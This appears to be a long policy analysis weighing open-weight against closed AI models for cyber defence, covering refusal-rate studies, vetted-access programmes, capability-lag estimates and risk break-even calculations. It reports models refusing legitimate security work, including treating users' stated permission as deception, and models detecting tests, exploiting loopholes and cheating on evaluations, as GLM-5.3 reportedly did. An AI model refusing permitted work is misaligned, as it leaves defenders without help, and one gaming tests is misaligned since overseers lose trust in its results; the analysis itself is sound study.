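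The main alternative to open models is to give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. The incident did not test this, because OpenAI had run such a programme since February but let Hugging Face join only after the intrusion. A defender already in the programme might have been able to do the analysis with a closed model.

If Hugging Face had been a member, though, it could have ended up sending its evidence to OpenAI, whose models had broken in, because neither company knew where the attack came from until 20 July. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have misused the evidence, but an investigator who does not yet know the source of an attack has some reason to keep it in-house.

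The case also weakens the July letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. OpenAI's internal model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, while Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as the older GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to read the logs. Finding an unknown flaw before an attacker does is harder, and having an equally capable model may matter more there.

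This incident also does not show whether open weights help attackers, because the attacking models were closed and their developer had reduced their safeguards.

### Who the defenders are

The general argument for open models in defence is that restricting access can hinder honest users more than criminals. Defenders are numerous and varied, and include hospitals, schools, small firms and the volunteers who maintain free software. Many have little money and no security staff. Some cannot easily prove who they are to a provider, such as a maintainer who works under a pseudonym or a researcher in a country the provider doesn't serve. Attackers get around restrictions by using models without safeguards or tricking models that have them.

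This is convincing evidence that open models let defenders work without a provider's permission, but less convincing evidence that they can afford to. Under Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be enough for a company without a large server. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, a school would need someone who knew how to set up the machines and what to ask the model. Most such organisations buy protection from a security company, which can get vetted access on their behalf or run an open model itself.

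### How often models refuse security work

The best measurement of these refusals uses old models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, but the rate varied widely:

| Model or task | Refusal rate |
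|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The refusal count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, both of which software identified by searching for typical phrases. The models refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as others. Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because riskier requests came with more explanation. The models had apparently learned to treat a claim of permission as a sign of deception.

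Models refused no log analysis requests in the competition, but closed models refused to analyze Hugging Face's logs, probably because those logs contained large volumes of live attack material. The refusal rate on students' questions is therefore a poor guide to how models will respond in a serious incident.

Refusals matter more when an AI agent does the work, because it may be unable to rephrase a question or ask a colleague. If an agent needs ten answers in a row and each has a 19.5% chance of refusal, it completes the job without a refusal 11% of the time (0.805¹⁰). At Llama's 6.6% refusal rate, it does so 51% of the time. These figures are illustrative because they assume each refusal is independent, while real refusals cluster on certain subjects.

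Llama had the lowest refusal rate, but it still refused some requests because developers train open models to refuse too. Someone who has the weights can remove that training, whereas a customer of a closed model has to wait for the provider to change it. Providers could also improve how their models decide what to refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model weigh the requested content's usefulness in an attack against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it, and ignore what users say about their intentions.

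Low refusal rates show that open models will attempt defensive work, but there is less evidence that they succeed at it. Hugging Face's reconstruction succeeded, but the closed models had refused to analyze the same logs, so the case doesn't allow a comparison of quality.

### Vetted access to closed models

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes its programme for vetted defenders, which launched in February 2026. OpenAI says that verified users of GPT-5.5 get narrower safeguards that allow work such as malware analysis and sorting vulnerabilities by urgency. In return, they have to protect their accounts against phishing so that a thief cannot use their privileges.

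Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April, letting selected companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that a later release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These results come from large, well-staffed companies.

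Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. OpenAI lets security vendors build its vetted-access model into the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other verification programme into three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The next day it launched a free, opt-in scanner for open-source projects, described in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The scanner is more useful to a volunteer with no budget than a large model they cannot run.

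Unlike open release, vetted access can give defenders a better model than attackers have, at least until open models catch up some months later. But someone else decides who gets access and for how long. For example, the export order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's security partners from Mythos 5 without notice. Defenders also have to apply before an emergency, just as Hugging Face advises preparing an open model in advance.

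### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A better model helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic's public records show how far fixes can lag behind discoveries and how hard that lag is to measure.

According to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026), the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the affected projects' maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629. In May, the same dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12% between May and November, while the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460.

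The security firm VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings separate from the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says VulnCheck counted 4,866 more that were reported but not marked as fixed. The two counts add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total, so VulnCheck and the dashboard differ on how many of the same reports have led to a patch.

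The ledger and the dashboard show very different trends. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger around the start of September, when the dashboard showed 421. Over the next two months the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, suspects careless record-keeping. Another possible reason is that the ledger omits details of a flaw until the flaw's disclosure period ends, so a patch may appear there late.

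Neither count is complete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but notes that these records omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some unpatched flaws are also not urgent. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the new scanner because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

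AI has so far been less help with repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with vetted access, to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom blocked every way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers chose hard cases and sometimes gave the models incomplete information, so the models would probably do better on easier flaws.

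Wider access to flaw-finding models through open weights is therefore of limited use to defenders while flaws are found faster than they can be fixed. Maintainers who cannot keep up with one company's reports would gain little from thousands more sent by strangers. Attackers can exploit the flaws they find without waiting for a maintainer to fix them.

### What decides which side gains more

If attackers and defenders get the same model, who benefits depends largely on how fast flaws are patched. Suppose a maintainer would find a certain flaw after 100 days and an attacker after 120, and a patch takes 30 days to write and install. The attacker can use the flaw for 10 days. If a new model makes both searches ten times faster, the maintainer finds the flaw on day 10 and the attacker on day 12, but the patch isn't installed until day 40, so the attacker has 28 days. If patching also drops to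 2 days, the attacker has none. In Anderson's theorem, equal help to both sides cancels out only because the theorem assumes that people fix flaws immediately.

Testing can also cost defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to check everything while an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw. If scanning a program costs $500, a company that relies on 2,000 programs would pay $1 million to scan them all, while an attacker could try ten for $5,000. But defenders can share the expense. If 10,000 companies use the same programs and split the cost of one set of scans, each pays $100. Cheap open models lower the cost for both sides, but defenders gain most when someone organises the work and passes on the fixes.

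An attacker has to succeed only once to get into an organisation's systems. If an organisation has 200 exposed systems, each with a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, there is an 87% chance of at least one way in. Halving the number of flaws lowers that only to 63%. Once inside, the attacker usually has to take many further steps, and the defender may need to notice just one. If each of ten steps has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, the defender catches the intruder 89% of the time.

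Willison quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents increase both the number of routes an attacker can try and the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. A model that reads logs quickly therefore helps most after a break-in, as GLM-5.2 did.

Equal access suits a company like Hugging Face, which runs its own systems. It closed the holes and rebuilt the affected machines within days. Equal access is more dangerous for a hospital whose equipment gets a software update once a year. The hospital cannot make much use of an open model, and depends on the manufacturer to find and fix the flaws before attackers have a model that can find them.

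## Measurements of how fast capabilities spread, and the time society has to adapt

In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Some supporters of openness conclude that restricting a powerful model is futile, because someone will soon openly release an equally capable one. The short lag makes permanent restriction unrealistic, but even a few months are useful if people spend them fixing weaknesses that a new model could exploit. Other supporters argue that early experience with weaker models helps society prepare for stronger ones, though much of the experience that has prompted defences so far came from closed models.

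### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers calculate capability lag by taking an open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. An estimate made just after a big open release is therefore lower than one made just before the next.

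By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' skill at cyberattacks on 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That put it four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are only weak evidence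 of how well the models could attack well-guarded systems.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. The two estimates overlap and come from different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

### Why the estimates differ

How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, appears to be depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts it 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The model was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and more than seven on the simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind on its own set of benchmarks.

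Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of that difference may instead arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score.

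Small differences in score can also mean large differences in time. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and its lag would have been over eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so a lag based on one model is rough. Averages are steadier, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in October 2025.

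Researchers disagree on whether open models' lag behind the frontier is shrinking or growing. In yaroslavvb's data, it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. In the LessWrong analysis, it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

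| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Its own benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
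| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

A lag in months also does not measure the difference in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task a model can complete, in hours of human work. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If task length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean closed models could do tasks more than four times as long.

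All these figures show how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have now reached. They do not show when open models will reach today's frontier. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The figures are also counted from the date a closed model became publicly available, and laboratories may have had equally strong private models earlier.

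### How capabilities spread

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who requested them, and a copy was online within a week, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Any limited-access scheme that hands over the weights has this weakness, because one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to leak them. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the risk of a leak is 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000.

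Published methods spread more slowly, because a rival still needs the money and skill to apply them. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Kimi K3 came from scaling known ingredients such as data, algorithms and architecture, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic have. The teams that repeated R1's training also worked from DeepSeek's paper.

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts, throws out bad answers and trains a weaker model on the rest. Within three weeks of LLaMA's release, Stanford researchers trained its smallest version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions fairly well and cost less than $600. Distillation on a larger scale is still cheap compared with training a frontier model. A million answers of 2,000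 tokens each would cost $60,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price of $30 per million output tokens.

A weaker model must already be fairly capable to benefit from distillation, and a provider can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of prompts. Nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model this way. A downloaded model also gives the weaker model's developer the probability of every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. Publishing weights therefore makes distillation easier, but selling access through an API allows it too. A model that only a few vetted partners can use is much harder to distil.

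Falling training costs have their main effect over years. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, the cost falls by only 44% in six months, which cannot by itself explain why open models are so close behind. But a training run that costs $500 million today would cost $5 million in four years, which many more organisations could afford. Running costs fall as well, and Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

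Capabilities can also spread through rival states, since a government cannot stop another country's laboratories from publishing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that ten weeks later, China's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure cyber skill, however, and Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is within Amodei's range.

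### Whether restriction is futile

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as a sign that governments no longer expect to keep the capabilities behind such attacks from malicious users, which would make it pointless to argue about who may use Anthropic's Mythos.

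The argument is strongest over the long term. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner says a government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on the few organisations with enough computing power to train them. But to keep a particular ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, it has to control more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that controlling nuclear weapons was very costly even with uranium as a physical bottleneck.

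This is a good argument against relying on permanent restriction. But even a temporary delay gives society time to prepare, so it is wrong to treat any delay as worthless, as people who call restriction futile often do. Toner herself supports delaying open equivalents of frontier models for this reason.

The futility argument also depends on another developer publishing its weights if one withholds them. Meta's move to a closed model in April 2026 is a partial test of this. AI Central reports that five other major laboratories were still releasing competitive open weights, and that open models stayed about four months behind the frontier. But Chinese developers had already overtaken Meta, so its move was unlikely to change the gap. The gap depends more on the few leading developers of open models, and they do not always publish their weights either. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, is closed.

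If three developers have equally strong models and each independently has a 60% chance of releasing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If one decides against release, the chance falls only to 84%, but a rule against release that binds all three reduces it to zero. The argument that withholding weights is futile because others will release theirs is therefore a better excuse for a single laboratory than an objection to a common rule. A common rule would have to include China, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had frontier open-weight models of its own. Hedlin also suggests that closed laboratories should sell American open-weight developers the right to distil the closed models.

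Publishing a model can also change when the next one is released, because it gives rivals something to fine-tune, distil and study, and puts pressure on them to publish too. R1's smaller versions, for example, came from training Alibaba's and Meta's open models on R1's outputs. Developers' expectation that others will publish can be self-fulfilling, even if most of them would have preferred to wait.

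An open model may also refuse fewer requests than the closed model it replaces. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology requests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So even if a closed model had the same abilities earlier, it had not made them available to everyone on the same terms.

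### What a six-month delay is worth to people fixing software

Suppose defenders got access on 1 April 2026 to a closed model that could find a serious flaw in a common web server, and an equally capable open model came out on 1 October. If defenders start at once and need three months to write and install a patch, they finish on 1 July, three months before attackers can download the open model. If they wait until October to start, attackers can exploit the flaw until January, so the six-month delay has postponed the danger without shortening it.

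If defenders start *s* months after the closed model appears, repairs take *r* months and open models lag the closed model by *L* months, the period of exposure is *s* + *r* − *L* months, or zero if that is negative. This assumes that attackers have no access to the closed model and do not find the flaw by other means.

| When defenders start | Time needed for repairs | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with a 6-month lag |
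|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 months | None | None |
| At once | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| When the open model appears | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The extra three months help only in the second row, where defenders act promptly but need a long time to finish, as a hospital with old equipment might. They don't help defenders who wait for the open model before acting, or those who would have finished without the extra time.

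Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software. An attacker with a new open model can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the patches. But the backlog of unpatched reports tripled over the same months, so more delay alone would not have cleared it.

Even a finished patch can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Once open models can do this, the time between publishing a fix and installing it becomes more dangerous. Software projects can use any delay before then to shorten that time.

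Delay also hurts defenders who cannot get access to the closed model, or whose requests it refuses, because they too have to wait for the open one.

### The argument for gradual exposure

OpenAI has long argued that society adapts better to a series of improving models than to one sudden leap. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. Under what the company calls iterative deployment, it releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one.

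This reasoning assumes that progress is steady. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that if progress came in one leap, people would learn little about tomorrow's models from today's, and the safest course would be to treat today's models with exaggerated caution. If progress is continuous, people can use what they learn from each model to prepare for the next. AISI's finding that cyber skill jumped in April 2026 falls somewhere between these cases, because the new models were of a familiar kind but improved faster than before.

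OpenAI at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), says the fear behind that decision was misplaced but led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so its caution was already a form of iterative deployment. If Brundage is right, holding back the strongest version of a model for some months is one way to expose society to it gradually.

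OpenAI argues for releasing products but is more cautious about releasing weights. It says that before developers share the weights of an increasingly capable model, they should consider how a malicious person could modify it.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change which capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm once people have them, which they call adaptation. They divide adaptation into three kinds. Against AI-written phishing emails, for instance, a company can make its employees' names harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence) and put false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal (remedy). Society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check that it worked, and then repeat the process.

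They argue that successful adaptation would allow more openness with less harm, but this does not imply that openness causes adaptation. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt before everyone has access.

Toner's idea of an "adaptation buffer" connects these arguments to the capability lag. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. During that time, governments could help power companies strengthen their networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts and modest delays to open release would both lengthen the buffer. Toner admits that it may still be too short if progress is very fast, or if someone finds a technique that makes already downloaded models much more dangerous. She also does not expect the strategy to work against AI systems that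 escape human control.

Supporters of open weights can cite Toner's argument against permanent restriction, but society has time to adapt partly because developers keep their best models closed for a while. If a laboratory released a frontier model's weights on the day it finished training, society would have only the period of advance warning in which to prepare.

### Whether exposure has led to adaptation

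The clearest response came in cybersecurity. AISI says that the jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings to prepare. Both models were closed, and Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners. The closed models showed which capabilities to prepare for, and the progress of open models made the warning more urgent because it implied that attackers would soon have similar tools. Some preparation did not depend on a model's release. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they anticipated AI systems that could find software flaws.

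Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI work, and they describe the known funding for them as small compared with investment in AI. The UK institute's grants for protecting society's systems totalled up to £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. OpenAI's foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers other causes.

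Public familiarity with AI has grown, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Most people first used the technology through hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT. But using a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach people what the next model could do, and Bengio and colleagues note that the value of public education about AI risks is uncertain.

Institutions have changed a little. Several large developers have signed a European code of practice that commits them to track and report serious incidents, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effect. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades even after the harm was widely understood. A six-month buffer gives developers enough time to patch a program, but legislatures rarely pass laws that quickly.

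Early exposure can also hurt people before society adapts. Bernardi and colleagues list sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse among the harms that open-weight models had already caused by 2024. Society may have learned from these cases, but only after the victims had been harmed.

Keeping weights closed lets a developer interrupt access to a model after people have started using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first made available to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. It could not have paused access if it had published the weights, although it could still have improved the next version.

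However, outsiders know about those failures only because OpenAI chose to describe them. Open weights let them investigate for themselves, including what a model does after someone removes its safeguards. Epoch AI's work on Firefox is an example, because a closed model might have refused to write the attacks and its provider might have blocked Epoch's account. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skill when Epoch used it, so independent researchers could learn a good deal from an open model without anyone releasing the weights of the most capable one.

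## How the case changes as models become more capable

Some supporters of open weights claim that publishing models makes AI safer overall, even after counting misuse. The claim is fairly convincing for models well behind the frontier. It becomes harder to defend as models improve, because the worst possible misuse becomes more harmful and nobody can take a release back. Weaker models also provide many of the benefits.

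### The premises of the safety claim

The claim has four premises:

1. Outsiders find flaws in open models that the developers would miss.
2. Open models help defenders protect themselves.
3. A world with many open models has fewer single points of failure than one that relies on a few closed suppliers.
4. Together, these gains exceed the harm done by people who misuse the models.

Outside scrutiny matters more as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, which makes a developer's own results less reassuring. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of Z.ai's model by Irregular, which evaluates AI models' cyber skills. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in some evaluations and violated its instructions in others. But fewer people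 can inspect a model as it grows. A 30-billion-parameter model runs on one graphics card, while Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators. Scans for hidden triggers have also worked less well on large models. Releasing a frontier model's weights therefore lets a few more well-equipped laboratories inspect it, but hardly any hobbyists.

Defence also matters more as models become more capable, but how much an open model helps depends on the threat. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse an attack within hours. If a model helps someone design a virus, a hospital with the same model still has to wait for a vaccine. Tse and colleagues accept that open weights can make society more resilient, because defenders can build local protections without waiting for a supplier. They think the effect on overall risk depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open models' capabilities do.

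The argument about single points of failure becomes stronger in one respect, because if governments and businesses come to depend on AI, whoever controls the best models will have a great deal of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A year-old model is a poor substitute, because the power comes from having the best one. However, publishing a very large model spreads power mainly to companies and governments with enough hardware to run it. Open models can also fail together, and Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications share a few open base models, one flaw can affect them all.

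Most of the other benefits don't require the most capable models. A clinic that summarises notes on an offline laptop can use an older model, and so can a firm that keeps one in reserve in case its supplier disappears. Both lose little if the most capable weights stay private for a while, though a bank that wants an agent to work for hours on confidential code would lose more.

As models become more capable, the premise that the benefits of open release outweigh the harm from misuse weakens most, because a model's capability limits the harm it can do. If a model cannot help with a serious attack, releasing it widely does not add to that risk, but once it can help, a single malicious user with a copy may be enough. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow.

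### A break-even calculation

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $2 billion in benefits that a hosted service would not, and would add a probability *p* of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected net benefit is

$2 billion − *p* × $500 billion,

which is zero when *p* = 2/500 = 0.4%, or one in 250. The release is worthwhile below that probability and harmful above it. These figures are only illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to both of them:

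| Benefit of release | Break-even *p* if the harm is $50 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $2 billion | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

The break-even points differ by a factor of 2,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster closely enough to tell 0.04% from 0.4%, so two people can reason carefully and still disagree about releasing a frontier model. The uncertainty hardly matters for a weak model. If the most harm it could do was $1 billion, publishing it for a $2 billion benefit would be worthwhile even if that harm were certain. The calculation also ignores who gains and who loses, and the victims of a disaster may have had none of the benefits.

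Whether to release a model also depends on what rivals have already released, because only the risk and benefit it adds count. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing this marginal risk. In the table below, the model would add a 0.6% chance of the $500 billion disaster if nobody had released anything like it.

| What rivals have already released | Remaining benefit | Added chance of disaster | Expected net benefit |
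|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | $2 billion | 0.6% | −$1 billion |
| An equally capable model | $0.2 billion | 0.06% | −$0.1 billion |
| An equally capable model with a restrictive licence | $0.8 billion | 0.06% | +$0.5 billion |
| A slightly weaker model that cannot complete the attack | $0.4 billion | 0.6% | −$2.6 billion |

If an equally capable open model is already available, releasing another adds less benefit and less risk, both reduced by the same proportion, so a release that would have done net harm still does, but less of it. The result changes if the existing model has a restrictive licence, because honest companies obey licences and attackers ignore them. A second release under a more permissive licence then still helps the companies but gives attackers little that is new. The most worrying case for frontier models is an attack that may become possible only above a certain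 level of capability. Benefits tend to grow gradually with capability, so a model just above that level can carry nearly all the risk while adding little to the benefits people already had.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase in risk. The most cyber-capable open model changed repeatedly in the summer of 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable when it came out in June. Kimi K3 then outscored it in CAISI's tests, and GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound even if each looks acceptable by itself.

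A rule that sets a fixed risk limit for each release can approve models that together are expected to do more harm than good. Suppose a regulator approves every model that adds no more than a 0.3% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. Ten models that each add 0.25% would all pass, and together they would create a chance of about 2.5%, an expected loss of more than $12 billion. If each model brought $0.5 billion in benefits, the total gain would be only $5 billion. A regulator that weighed each model's benefit against its risk would have rejected all ten, because each adds an expected loss of $1.25 billion.

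Because release is irreversible, a developer can gain by waiting to learn more about the risk. Suppose release would bring a benefit of $2 billion but add a risk of $500 billion in harm. The added risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, and six months of testing would show which. Publishing at once has an expected value of $2 billion − 0.5% × $500 billion = −$0.5 billion. If waiting costs $0.5 billion of the benefit, the developer can still publish only when the risk turns out to be low, which is worth ½ × ($1.5 billion − $0.5 billion) = +$0.5 billion. Waiting is less valuable for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it when a problem appears. The example assumes the tests are accurate, which is less certain for models that behave differently when tested.

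### How positions have moved

Worries about openness at the frontier predate open-weight chatbots. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the long term, he worried more about competition between developers than about misuse. If developers share their code and science, several may approach advanced AI at the same time, and the leader may lose its place if it adopts a safety measure that slows it down or limits performance. Sharing safety techniques does not have this drawback.

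Bostrom's concern conflicts with Lambert's hope that open models will slow frontier development by cutting the laboratories' profits. Both effects could occur together, since open models can make leading less profitable and also help competitors catch up. Developers would then have less money to race with and less time to spend on safety.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that he expected open models to be safer because many people could examine them. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep malicious users in check. This reasoning applies well to spam and fraud, where defenders can outspend attackers, but poorly to biological weapons, because a vaccine takes time to produce and distribute even with more computing power.

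A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta was by then spending heavily to reach the frontier, so it also had commercial reasons for caution. It has since launched a closed flagship model, but it then published open models, including one small enough to run on a personal device.

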